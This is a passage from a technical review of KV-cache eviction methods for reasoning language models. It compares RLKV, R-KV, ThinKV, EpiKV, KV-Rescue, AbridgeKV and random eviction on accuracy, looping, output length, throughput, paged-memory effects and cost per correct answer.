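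After training, the operator chooses what share of the heads to restrict, starting with those that have the lowest α. Restricted heads keep only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64. With 40 percent of heads restricted, the cache for an 8,000-token trace still takes up about 60 percent of its original memory, and it keeps growing with the trace. RLKV saves far less memory than ThinKV reports saving.

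The table shows accuracy for the distilled Llama model. DuoAttention, an earlier method, also divides heads into two groups but selects them with a memory test.

| Benchmark and full-cache score | Method | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 83.0% | RLKV | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 |
| | DuoAttention | 84.4 | 81.6 | 69.0 | 28.6 |
| | R-KV | 79.8 | 77.8 | 56.8 | 18.8 |
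| AIME 2024, 36.7% | RLKV | 36.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| | DuoAttention | 33.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| | R-KV | 26.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

RLKV kept its accuracy until about 40 percent of the cache was gone, then lost it quickly. With the two other models, it could remove between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the task. The distilled 7B Qwen model was the hardest to compress, which Du and colleagues link to its design, in which each KV head serves seven attention heads instead of four. A slightly larger window improves accuracy and uses little extra memory. With 60 percent of heads restricted, the Llama model scored 75.0 percent on MATH-500 with the usual window and 80.4 percent with a window of the first 32 tokens and the latest 128. It scored 80.8 percent with the full cache in that test.

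When a serving program handled many requests at once, the Llama model finished MATH-500 1.56 times as fast with 40 percent of heads restricted and 2.06 times as fast with 60 percent. Accuracy stayed level at the first setting and fell from 79.4 to 73.8 percent at the second.

R-KV performs much worse here than in its own paper, where Cai and colleagues reported 81.3 percent on MATH-500 with a cache about a third as long as the average output. Du and colleagues set R-KV's budget in proportion to the length of each trace. They argue that a fixed budget leaves short traces uncompressed, which inflates the average score. Cai and colleagues sampled tokens, while Du and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely one, which can encourage repetition and may also have hurt R-KV.

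### Retrieval heads and reasoning heads

Research on long prompts had identified retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant information from far back in the text. DuoAttention identifies them by restricting heads on an artificial recall task and measuring how much the model's output changes in a single pass. RLKV evaluates heads using complete answers, so it also captures small errors that build up over thousands of tokens.

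Du and colleagues compared the two groups by restricting heads in order of rank, starting with the highest, and measuring the drop in accuracy. In the distilled Llama and Qwen models, restricting RLKV's top heads did much more damage than restricting the top retrieval heads or random heads. In Qwen3-4B, restricting RLKV's heads did about as much damage as restricting retrieval heads. The comparison partly favors RLKV, because RLKV ranks heads by their effect on answers and the test measures the same effect. Du and colleagues also don't report how many heads belong to both groups, so "reasoning heads" and "retrieval heads" may overlap.

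The errors give some further evidence that the two groups of heads differ. The researchers looked only at problems that the model solved with a full cache, and sorted the failures into repetition, wrong answers and answers that ran past the length limit. In one case of repetition, the model repeatedly wrote the same false factorization of 1,111. Restricting retrieval heads mostly led to overlong answers that stayed fluent but never reached a solution, while restricting RLKV's heads mostly caused repetition and wrong answers. Qwen3-4B did not follow this pattern on two benchmarks when 80 percent of its heads were restricted.

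RLKV's training used mathematics problems with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, but the method also worked on LongReason, a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens. With 60 percent of heads restricted, the Llama model scored 45.3 percent with RLKV and 35.3 percent with DuoAttention, compared with 49.3 percent with the full cache. RLKV's heads may therefore include many that retrieve information from long text in general, which would make the two groups less distinct.

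RLKV also tests some heads more cleanly than switching off receiver heads did. A restricted head still sees the latest tokens, so any damage comes from losing more distant ones. However, RLKV can't identify which earlier steps a head needs, because each head has a single α for all text. Du and colleagues present their results as helping to explain reasoning models as well as saving memory. Their compression method provides evidence for interpretability, the reverse of what happened with ThinKV.

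## Checking that answers survive compression

The same compression method can score very differently in two papers. ThinKV lost at most 5 points in its own paper but up to 38 in Li's reimplementation. Errors in the reimplementation may explain some of this gap, but the way researchers run a test can also change a score by tens of points.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the full and compressed caches on the same model and problems, and gives every compression method the same cache budget. It also handles the prompt the same way for every method, because a method that never evicts the question has an advantage unrelated to how it scores the reasoning.

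Less visible settings matter too. After an eviction, the software can leave the remaining tokens at their original positions or renumber them to close the gaps. In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) ran H2O both ways on 100 MATH-500 problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a budget of 512 tokens. H2O scored 61 percent with the original positions and 1 percent with renumbered positions, and every renumbered run continued to the length limit. Hu and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with H2O and attributed it to the loss of milestone tokens, but renumbering could also have caused it. Kolawole and Smith add that LongFlow's published test code penalises repetition for every method, which hides loops that eviction can cause.

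The test should cover several kinds of task, not only mathematics. For each method, researchers should record accuracy, the number of tokens written and the number of answers that never finished, because accuracy can be low either when a model reasons badly or when it fails to stop.

### Why 30 problems need many samples

Many compression papers rely on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i in one run, and it attempts each problem k times, the standard error of its average score on those problems is:

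standard error = √(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ 30k)

Each problem adds the most variance, 0.25, when the model solves it half the time, and none when the model always or never solves it. Suppose the variance averages 0.10 across problems. The difference between two caches' scores has a standard error √2 times that of a single score, because both scores are noisy. The 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error of the difference.

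| Runs per problem | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | ±16 |
| 4 | 4.1 | ±8 |
| 16 | 2.0 | ±4 |
| 64 | 1.0 | ±2 |

With one run per problem, a 10-point gap can easily arise by chance. Even with 16 runs per problem, TriAttention's 3.3-point lead over LazyEviction on AIME 2024 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Cai and colleagues use 64 runs per problem, which is enough to detect losses of 2 or 3 points.

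Extra runs reduce the noise on these 30 problems but reveal little about accuracy on other problems. If the model's average accuracy is 50 percent in this example, the choice of problems alone gives its score a margin of error of about 14 points, however often it repeats them. This affects a comparison between two caches less, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores, but only testing more problems can solve it. Kolawole and Smith pooled three years of AIME and ran each of the 90 problems once. Each score had a margin of error of about 9 points, and none of their 40 comparisons between methods remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

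Some researchers avoid repeated runs by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. This makes a result repeatable on one machine, but it amounts to relying on a single sample. When Kolawole and Smith changed the GPU and the software version, the score of one of their methods rose from 68 to 74 percent on the same 100 problems.

### Eight benchmarks with very small caches

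Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison so far in *Hold Onto That Thought*. The eight benchmarks cover mathematics, logic, common sense and reading comprehension. They tested four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them on all eight benchmarks, along with the non-reasoning model Llama 3.1 8B. Cache budgets ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens.

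Liu and colleagues adapted SnapKV to decoding and called their version SnapKV-D. After every 128 new tokens, it keeps the older tokens that receive the most attention from the latest 128. They also tested KNorm, which ignores attention and evicts the tokens with the longest key vectors. These are the results for the distilled Llama model:

| Method | GSM8K, 128 tokens (%) | GSM8K, 512 tokens (%) | MATH-500, 128 tokens (%) | MATH-500, 512 tokens (%) |
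|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. SnapKV-D or H2O led in nearly every test of a reasoning model, and SnapKV-D usually beat H2O. With the ordinary Llama model, the best method depended on the benchmark.

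SnapKV-D's scores are surprisingly good. In Cai and colleagues' test, SnapKV lost 8 points on MATH-500 with 1,024 tokens, while here SnapKV-D loses 4 with only 128. The length limit explains some of the difference. It lowered the full-cache score to 46 percent, compared with 82 in Cai and colleagues' test, so the remaining successes came mostly from problems with short solutions. But the limit doesn't explain why SnapKV-D did as well with 128 tokens as with 512. It would be worth checking whether the software held the cache to its budget, especially since the paper's memory measurements leave out SnapKV-D.

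R-KV's scores in Liu and colleagues' tests are suspiciously low. It never exceeded 34 percent on GSM8K with a reasoning model, whereas Tian and colleagues measured 74 to 87 percent with the same budget of 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues added R-KV to their test software themselves, and differences between the two implementations of R-KV may explain much of the gap.

The paper's own count does not support its suggestion that attention-based rules succeed because they keep the names and quantities a problem depends on. With a 128-token cache and the distilled Llama model, SnapKV-D and KNorm both kept 68 percent of these words on GSM8K, but SnapKV-D scored 72 percent and KNorm scored zero.

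### Loops and wrong answers

Kolawole and Smith used greedy decoding on 495 MATH-500 problems with a budget of 1,024 tokens. They divided errors into answers that finished but were wrong and answers that reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens. EpiKV is their own method, and the ThinKV figures come from their own version of ThinKV.

| Method | Llama 8B, unfinished | Llama 8B, finished but wrong | Qwen 7B, unfinished | Qwen 7B, finished but wrong |
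|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

With the Qwen model, RaaS caused 45 more errors than the full cache, and 44 of them were unfinished answers. H2O's extra errors on Qwen were also mostly unfinished answers, but on Llama they were evenly split between unfinished answers and finished answers that were wrong. Only ThinKV added large numbers of both kinds.

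In one unfinished answer, the model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. It found the correct answer, 2220, restated it 279 times and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the token limit. Kolawole and Smith reran 39 unfinished answers with the limit doubled to 16,384 tokens, but 28 still didn't finish, and accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 points.

Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. The Llama model made 149 errors with RaaS and 149 with the full cache, but it solved 42 problems only with RaaS and another 42 only with the full cache. On most of these 84 problems, its output ended in a loop with one cache and finished with the other.

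A steady number of wrong answers doesn't prove that the finished reasoning is undamaged, because the model can get stuck in loops on problems it would otherwise have answered wrongly. This seems to have happened on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the Llama model and EpiKV, unfinished answers rose from 76 to 101 and wrong ones fell from 63 to 43.

Greedy decoding may also exaggerate the number of loops, since it encourages repetition. Even with a full cache, the Llama model failed to finish 18 percent of the problems and scored 69.9 percent, about 12 points lower than when Cai and colleagues sampled its answers.

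### Scoring tokens without the attention matrix

To keep FlashAttention usable, Kolawole and Smith looked for a signal other than attention weights. They measure how far the model's internal state moves from one token to the next. If hₗ(t) is the vector that layer l produces for token t, the change is:

changeₗ(t) = |hₗ(t) − hₗ(t − 1)|

These changes drift as a trace gets longer. The method therefore converts each one into z, the number of standard deviations above its average over the latest 64 tokens. For the distilled Llama model, the score combines two layers:

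score(t) = z₁₀(t) − z₂₁(t)

To choose the layers, the researchers overwrote stretches of 32 tokens in correct traces and checked whether the answer changed. Overwriting a stretch tended to change the answer where layer 10 showed large movements, and tended not to where layer 21 did. The correlations were weak, at 0.14 and −0.11, though the total attention used by H2O did worse at 0.05. Part of the effect came from the filler, an end-of-text token that could prompt the model to stop. With random tokens as filler, the average correlation in the middle layers fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

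With the Llama model and 1,024 tokens, this score alone reached 63.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.9 percent for RaaS and 70.3 percent for the full version of EpiKV. Every 128 steps, the full version recomputes the attention from the last eight queries in a single layer. According to the paper, it then uses this attention to choose which tokens to keep within each segment, and the movement score no longer affects the ranking. EpiKV can therefore run in vLLM without changes to vLLM's attention routines, though it still depends on attention.

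The added attention helps mainly by preventing loops. Together with a change that fills any unused cache space, it reduced unfinished answers from 122 to 91. But filling that space according to the movement score raised unfinished answers from 23 to 38 on the first 100 problems, even though the cache held more tokens. The movement score is fixed when the model writes a token, so it doesn't change when the model stops using that token.

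### Why studies disagree about output length

Ramachandran and colleagues ran R-KV with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench and found that eviction did not make outputs longer. But Tian and colleagues, Li, and Liu and colleagues all found longer outputs under eviction.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the cache relative to the trace. Kolawole and Smith recorded output lengths on 100 MATH-500 problems, using the distilled Llama model and EpiKV without the added attention:

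| Budget (tokens) | Average output (tokens) | Runs that reached the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3,056 | 14 |
| 4,096 | 3,098 | 14 |
| 2,048 | 3,031 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 3,564 | 25 |
| 512 | 4,062 | 37 |

Length hardly changed until the budget fell below 2,048 tokens, and the increase below that came entirely from runs that never finished. Assuming 8,192 tokens for each unfinished run, the finished answers averaged about 2,220 tokens with the full cache and 1,640 with a budget of 512. This drop is probably because many of the problems that need long traces ended in loops with the smaller budget.

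R-KV shows the same dependence on budget. In *KV-Rescue*, Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes much shorter solutions. On GSM8K, the average output was 307 tokens with either the full cache or a budget of 512, but 619 with a budget of 64. On MATH-500, it was 673 tokens with the full cache, 670 with a budget of 512 and 960 with a budget of 64. R-KV also kept the latest 128 tokens on top of its budget, so at 512 the cache could hold nearly all of an average MATH-500 solution.

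The compression method also affects output length. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the distilled Llama model generated an average of 1,727 tokens on MATH-500 with the full cache, 2,001 with KNorm and 1,655 with StreamingLLM. In one run with KNorm, it kept redefining the values of stickers and buttons in a word problem and never gave an answer. The limit of 2,048 tokens hid most of any increase in length, because no method's average could exceed the full-cache average by more than 19 percent.

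Ramachandran and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible at cache budgets where few runs loop, but not in general. They themselves saw endless loops when they removed whole segments from the cache. GPT-OSS-20B may also be less prone to looping than the small distilled models, but none of the other studies tested that model.

### Recovering lost accuracy with a second model

KV-Rescue pairs a large model that has a compressed cache with a small one that keeps the whole trace. Cheong and colleagues expect the two models to make different mistakes, because the large one lacks information and the small one lacks ability. With a 7B and a 1.5B model on MATH-500, always picking the better of their two answers would have recovered 79 percent of the accuracy lost to eviction.

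The method applies this idea at every step of a solution. Both models generate a next step, and a third model, trained to grade reasoning, selects one. Both models then continue from that step. A detector also stops the large model when its text becomes incoherent or repetitive. It detects incoherence by high uncertainty about the next token, and repetition by compressing the latest text with gzip, which shrinks repetitive text much more than normal text.

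The researchers tested this on MATH-500 with R-KV and a budget of 64 tokens, drawing eight candidates per step from each model:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Runaway traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.0 | 2.4 |
| Eviction alone | 52.8 | 13.4 |
| With the small model | 81.8 | 2.8 |
| With the detector as well | 82.2 | 0.2 |

Across five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, KV-Rescue recovered an average of 87 percent of the lost accuracy. All four versions used the grading model, so grading alone can't explain the recovery.

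Runaway traces rose by 11 points while accuracy fell by 31, so many of the errors with such a small cache seem to be ordinary wrong answers, unlike in Kolawole and Smith's tests with 1,024 tokens. However, the count of runaway traces includes only wrong solutions with at least 256 steps and could miss a loop inside a single step.

KV-Rescue also needs memory for two more models, whose 8.5 billion parameters take about 17 GB at 16 bits. With the 72B model, eviction saves roughly 1 GB for a trace of 4,096 tokens, so an operator would need about 17 such traces at once to make up for the extra weights. The small model's cache raises that number. Cheong and colleagues limited the context to 4,096 tokens, so it remains unclear how well the method works on traces of 30,000 tokens.

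### Instructions and refusals

Even a test that records accuracy, length and loops can miss changes in how a model follows instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, compressing only the prompt. The prompts contained requirements that a program can check, such as writing in a particular language.

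Compliance with some kinds of instruction fell much faster than with others as the cache shrank, and the models ended up ignoring some instructions completely. The effect depended on the model, the eviction method and the order of the instructions. Average compliance can hide such failures. If a model follows each of ten equally common instructions 90 percent of the time, then starts ignoring one of them completely, its average falls only to 81 percent.

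Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to uneven eviction, in which a method deletes far more of one instruction than of another. They propose deleting a similar share of tokens from every instruction and letting developers mark words that the method must keep. Both changes improved compliance at the same level of compression. KNorm still performed poorly despite evicting fairly evenly across instructions, because it deleted the wrong tokens within them.

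Compression can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when it stays accurate on ordinary tasks. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, found this with Llama 3.1 8B and added a penalty to the eviction score to preserve refusals. The penalty improved safety but made the model slightly less useful. Too strong a penalty was counterproductive because the method then deleted content the model needed to respond properly.

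Both studies compressed prompts for models that do not write long reasoning traces. The risk may be smaller for rules such as RaaS, which never evict the prompt, than for H2O or R-KV, which can delete parts of it while the model reasons. To measure this, researchers would need to give reasoning models several instructions, and requests they should refuse, then check their behaviour after thousands of tokens of compressed reasoning.

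## Working out the saving per answer

Papers on compression usually report the memory a method saves or the tokens per second it adds. An operator pays for machine time and wants correct answers, so the more useful figure is:

cost per correct answer = (machine cost per second ÷ throughput) × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

The part in brackets is the cost of one token. Multiplying it by the length gives the cost of an answer, and dividing by accuracy spreads the cost of wrong answers over the right ones. When two caches run on the same machine, its price cancels out:

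saving = throughput ratio × accuracy ratio ÷ length ratio

Each ratio divides the figure for the compressed cache by the figure for the full one. The formula does not include memory, so a cache that is 90 percent smaller lowers costs only if it raises throughput without making answers much longer or worse. The formula also gives a wrong answer a value of zero, which is too high where mistakes are expensive.

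### From memory to throughput

Cai and colleagues measured R-KV's throughput with an 8B Llama model on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The model generated about 16,000 tokens per request. Two rows show a single request, and the others show the largest batch that fit in memory.

| Cache | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 69 | 69 |
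| R-KV, 1,024 tokens | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Full | 30 | 347 | 11.6 |
| R-KV, 8,847 tokens (54%) | 46 | 585 | 12.7 |
| R-KV, 5,570 tokens (34%) | 82 | 797 | 9.7 |
| R-KV, 1,638 tokens (10%) | 271 | 2,300 | 8.5 |
| R-KV, 1,024 tokens | 402 | 3,189 | 7.9 |

A single request ran only 17 percent faster. With a tenth of the cache, the batch grew ninefold and throughput rose 6.6-fold. The researchers say throughput grew less than the batch because very large batches use up the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Each request also slowed down, so a user would wait 32 minutes for the full output instead of 23.

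The gain depends heavily on how much cache the task needs. R-KV needed 54 percent of the cache to stay within 2 points of full accuracy on MATH-500 with the 14B Qwen model. With that much cache, the Llama model's throughput rose by a factor of only 1.7.

An A100 can read its entire memory in roughly 40 milliseconds, but a baseline step with the full cache and 30 requests took 86 milliseconds. The software therefore left much of the memory bandwidth unused, and a better-tuned serving program could give a different ratio.

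Ramachandran and colleagues report a larger gain for ThinKV. On the same type of GPU, with outputs of 32,000 tokens, the distilled Llama model handled 13 requests at once with the full cache and generated 298 tokens per second. With ThinKV and a budget of 2,048 tokens, it handled 290 requests and generated 4,688 tokens per second, 15.8 times as many. But with GPT-OSS-20B and a budget of 1,024 tokens, ThinKV increased throughput by a factor of only 1.5.

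The main reason is that the second test ran eight requests with either cache, so ThinKV could save time only by loading less data at each step. In the first test, it served 22 times as many requests, each at about 70 percent of the original speed, which made total throughput 15.8 times as high. The tests also used different models and budgets, but the smaller budget can't explain the smaller gain. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the Llama model wrote 28 times as many tokens per second at its largest batch size as it did with the full cache.

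Output length also affects the comparison. The full cache left room for 30 requests at 16,000 tokens but only 13 at 32,000, so tests with longer outputs tend to show larger gains for a fixed budget.

The largest batch isn't always the fastest, either. In ThinKV's tests, the faster of two versions of R-KV generated 3,539 tokens per second with 256 requests and 2,321 with 268. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and its claim that ThinKV is up to 5.8 times as fast as R-KV is based on results from the larger batch.

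### When answers get longer

R-KV's throughput test and ThinKV's large-batch test fix the length of the output, so they cannot detect whether compression makes a model write more. In *ABRIDGEKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) published a test that can. (This is not the Cai of the R-KV paper.) They trained a 4B Qwen model to reason, then ran it with R-KV in vLLM on an H100. The model attempted 446 competition problems eight times each, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The last column below is the average length divided by the accuracy.

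| Cache | Accuracy (%) | Average output (tokens) | Runs reaching the limit (%) | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.8 | 13,162 | 3.4 | 30,100 |
| R-KV, 4,096 tokens | 42.6 | 18,428 | 31.7 | 43,300 |
| R-KV, 2,048 tokens | 35.6 | 22,230 | 55.8 | 62,400 |

R-KV generated 40 percent more tokens than the full cache with the larger budget and 69 percent more with the smaller one. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, R-KV would have needed 2.1 times the full cache's throughput to take the same time per correct answer. It took longer than the full cache to finish a problem, even though the researchers gave each method the batch size at which it finished fastest. They attribute this to the extra tokens and the time spent compressing the cache.

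Some of their choices probably slowed R-KV down. Their version compressed the cache every 64 tokens instead of every 128, and generation paused each time. R-KV also competed with their own method. Still, their scoring code gave exactly the same results as the original, and slow software alone would not make a model write more tokens.

Nearly a third of the runs with 4,096 tokens reached the limit, yet accuracy fell by only about 1 point. The grader accepted the last marked answer, so some of these runs may have found the right answer and kept generating. If so, an operator could avoid part of the extra cost by stopping the model once it has answered.

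Longer outputs reduce the saving, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an A100 costs $1.80 an hour, and a model writes 15,500 tokens per answer and gets half of its answers right. A correct answer costs 4.5 cents at 347 tokens per second and 0.67 cents at R-KV's 2,300 tokens per second, a saving of a factor of 6.6. If the outputs are 40 percent longer, the cost rises to 0.94 cents and the factor falls to 4.7. If they are 69 percent longer, the factor falls to 3.9. The loss of accuracy that Cai, Yang and colleagues measured with the smaller budget would reduce it further, to 3.2.

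This illustration combines measurements from different setups, so it does not predict the saving on any real system. The throughput comes from an 8B Llama model on an A100, and the lengths come from a 4B Qwen model with larger cache budgets. In the one test that measured everything together, R-KV saved no time.

Lower accuracy can reduce the saving per answer as much as extra length does. Mao and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 57.1 percent on AIME 2024 with the full cache and 25.4 percent when R-KV compressed the cache to 2,048 tokens. That drop alone would more than double the average number of attempts per correct answer. Retrying does not always help, because a model may never solve some problems with a compressed cache.

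### Why deleting tokens may not free memory

According to *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025), operators commonly use FlashAttention and PagedAttention in production, and both make eviction harder.

FlashAttention doesn't store the attention weights, so a rule that uses them must recompute them. This takes little compute if the rule uses only a few queries. R-KV recomputes attention for eight queries and also compares all the keys with one another, yet it was less than 1 percent slower than SnapKV in most of Cai and colleagues' tests. *PagedEviction* (2025) avoids the recomputation by estimating importance from the keys and values, which are already in memory.

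PagedAttention, the scheme vLLM introduced, divides the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens. The software can reuse a block for another request only when every token in it has been evicted. Mao and colleagues give the example of evicting 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, and say that almost no blocks become free because the remaining 1,600 tokens are spread over about 1,000 blocks. That is slightly too pessimistic if the remaining tokens are scattered at random, since about 19 percent of the blocks would then be empty (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). Even so, evicting 90 percent of the tokens would free only about a fifth of the memory.

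The problem is worse if each attention head keeps a different set of tokens, because a block holds the entries of all the heads in a layer and can't be freed while any head still uses one of its tokens. R-KV's own versions for vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, therefore keep or drop each token for all heads together. Cai and colleagues measured their 90 percent saving without paging and acknowledge that adapting R-KV to paging is difficult.

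One remedy is to move the surviving tokens together until whole blocks are empty. Mao and colleagues describe two ways to do this for TriAttention. The software can slide all of them forwards in order, or it can move only the newest tokens into the gaps. In their small example, the first method copies 18 tokens to free a block and the second copies 3, but the second must track each token's original position.

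When Ramachandran and colleagues ran R-KV with a budget of 1,024 tokens, pausing to move the tokens it kept made each output token take up to 37 times as long to generate. Moving them while the GPU computed attention for the next layer avoided the pause, but the two tasks competed for memory access, which slowed attention by up to 35 percent.

These figures probably overstate the overhead of R-KV when it is used as designed. Ramachandran and colleagues' version evicted tokens at 83 percent of the decoding steps, and evicting and moving tokens took up a third of the processing time. The published R-KV compresses the cache once every 128 tokens, or at less than 1 percent of the steps.

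ThinKV avoids moving tokens by marking the evicted ones and later writing new tokens of the same type over them. This works because attention gives the same result whatever order the tokens are stored in, provided that each key carries its original position. With 256 requests and no quantization, ThinKV generated 5,298 tokens per second on an A100, about 1.5 times as many as the faster version of R-KV.

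### Support in serving systems

*KV-Compress* (2024) noted that eviction methods had been slow to reach the serving programs vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. By 2026, researchers had published modifications to vLLM for methods including R-KV and TriAttention, but support in the standard programs was still limited.

According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Sparse attention (e.g., H2O)*, vLLM does not natively let different heads keep different tokens. Another reply, in *Support for (sparse) key value caching*, says that vLLM can quantize the cache but that its main version can't discard part of it as H2O does. Both replies are undated, so they are weak evidence about the current version.

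TensorRT-LLM supports eviction mainly for long prompts. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention* lists two methods that its general framework supports, RocketKV and DeepSeek's sparse attention. *RocketKV* (Behnam, Fu and colleagues, 2025) permanently deletes tokens from the input, then reads only a selection of the rest while the model writes. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention in TensorRT LLM* describes a similar split for standard models, where the framework compresses the cache during prefill but only computes attention selectively during decoding. Neither RocketKV nor DeepSeek's sparse attention shrinks the stored reasoning trace.

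"Eviction" can be misleading in a product's documentation. TensorRT-LLM keeps the cached blocks of finished requests in case a later request starts with the same text, and NVIDIA also calls deleting those blocks "eviction". Deleting them has no effect on an answer the model is still writing.

Operators can also move the cache elsewhere instead of deleting it. In September 2026, the vLLM project described a feature that stores parts of the cache in a computer's ordinary memory and can transfer them between machines. This loses no information, but the saving depends on how often the GPU has to fetch the data back.

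### Models trained for a smaller cache

Cai, Yang and colleagues argue that eviction makes outputs longer because the model never learned to work with missing tokens. Their method, AbridgeKV, trains the model to summarise its cache as it writes. After every 512 tokens, the software adds 256 "pause tokens", extra inputs that produce no text. The pause tokens' keys and values summarise the block, and the software then deletes the block's original entries. Each layer keeps 64 to 256 of the summary entries, 128 on average, so the stored trace shrinks to a quarter of its size.

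On the same 446 problems, AbridgeKV scored 43.0 percent and used an average of 13,257 tokens, both almost the same as with the full cache. In vLLM on a fully loaded H100, it finished a problem 3.2 times as fast. The gain again depended on batch size. With sequences of 16,000 tokens, throughput was 1.05 times that of the full cache for one request, 1.38 times for 8 and 2.43 times for 32.

The summaries lose detail. When the researchers inserted a random four-digit number into a trace and later prompted the model for it, the model recalled it 73 percent of the time with AbridgeKV and 98 percent with the full cache. The method also requires training on long reasoning traces, for which the researchers used 2 billion tokens. They have measured accuracy only for one small model on mathematics, so the result may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

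They also tested whether attention in the uncompressed model could be used to divide the cache budget. Setting each head's share from attention statistics gave 41.1 percent accuracy, no better than the 41.5 percent from equal shares. The better allocation, which reached 43.0 percent, came from measuring how much the compressed model degraded when each layer lost half its summary entries.

DeepSeek builds the saving into the architecture. With latent attention, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about a seventh as much memory per token as Llama 3.1 405B's. R-KV's 10 percent setting saves more, at tenfold, but latent attention doesn't delete any tokens or leave gaps in paged memory.

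DeepSeek's later sparse attention, introduced with its V3.2 models, adds a small trained network that selects which earlier tokens each query attends to. This saves computation and memory access on long traces, but every token stays in the cache, as with Quest.

It is hard to say whether these designs save more per answer than eviction, because nobody can remove latent attention from a finished DeepSeek model to see what an answer would cost without it. The designs have a practical advantage, since the model learns to work within their limits during training, whereas eviction changes which tokens the model can attend to after training. Operators could combine the two, but eviction would probably save less money on a model whose cache is already small, because the cache would limit the batch size less often.

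Outsiders cannot fill in the formula for the leading closed models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the cache size per token, the typical batch size or the throughput of each machine. It is also not publicly known whether they discard parts of a reasoning trace while a model is writing. Outsiders can't work these details out from prices, which also include profit margins. If these companies already use compact caches, the gains that researchers measure against a full Llama cache would overstate what eviction could save them.

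## Testing whether the attention analysis did the work

An eviction rule can work well even if the idea behind it is wrong. R-KV and TriAttention rank tokens by signals that their designers found by studying repetition and attention, but both also make simpler choices, such as always keeping the latest tokens. Replacing the ranking with random numbers and leaving everything else alone can show how much the ranking contributes. The papers that introduced these two rules omit this control, but *Random Attention*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Salesforce and two universities, includes it.

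### How random eviction works

The method never evicts the prompt, which includes the system instructions and the question. After every 64 new tokens, each KV head sets aside those 64, draws a random number for every other token outside the prompt, and keeps the tokens with the highest numbers until its budget is full. The heads draw separately, so they keep different tokens.

A token has to survive a new draw every round. With a budget of K tokens and a prompt of p tokens, its chance of lasting n rounds in a given head is:

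chance of survival = [(K − p) ÷ (K − p + 64)]ⁿ

With a budget of 1,024 and a prompt of 90 tokens, a token has about a 0.94 chance of being kept in each round. A head therefore loses half the tokens of a passage within the next 700 or so tokens. This favours recent text, although the method computes no score.

The researchers ran the method on three Qwen3 models, with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion. The six tasks were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 and 2026 AIME, the HMMT mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench. Budgets were about a quarter of a typical trace, or a third for code. The models attempted each competition problem 16 times and the other problems two or four times.

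The comparison methods were SnapKV, R-KV, TriAttention and VaSE, a 2026 method that keeps the tokens whose value vectors contain the widest range of numbers. VaSE then fills the remaining space by sampling tokens at random, weighted by SnapKV's score. The researchers ran R-KV with λ at 0.5 because the 0.1 that Cai and colleagues recommend scored 7 to 9 points lower on Qwen3-4B. The table shows accuracy in four of the settings, with the two AIME years pooled.

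| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen3-4B, AIME (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond (%) | Qwen3-32B, LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 88.6 |
| Random | 87.4 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 80.6 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 59.2 | 68.4 | 83.4 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 79.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 49.4 | 63.6 | 77.9 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 60.9 |

The main results cover three of the models and include 60 comparisons between random eviction and another method. Random eviction did significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one, which was against TriAttention on code with Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B adds 20 comparisons, and random eviction lost three of those. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the wins and losses could be due to chance.

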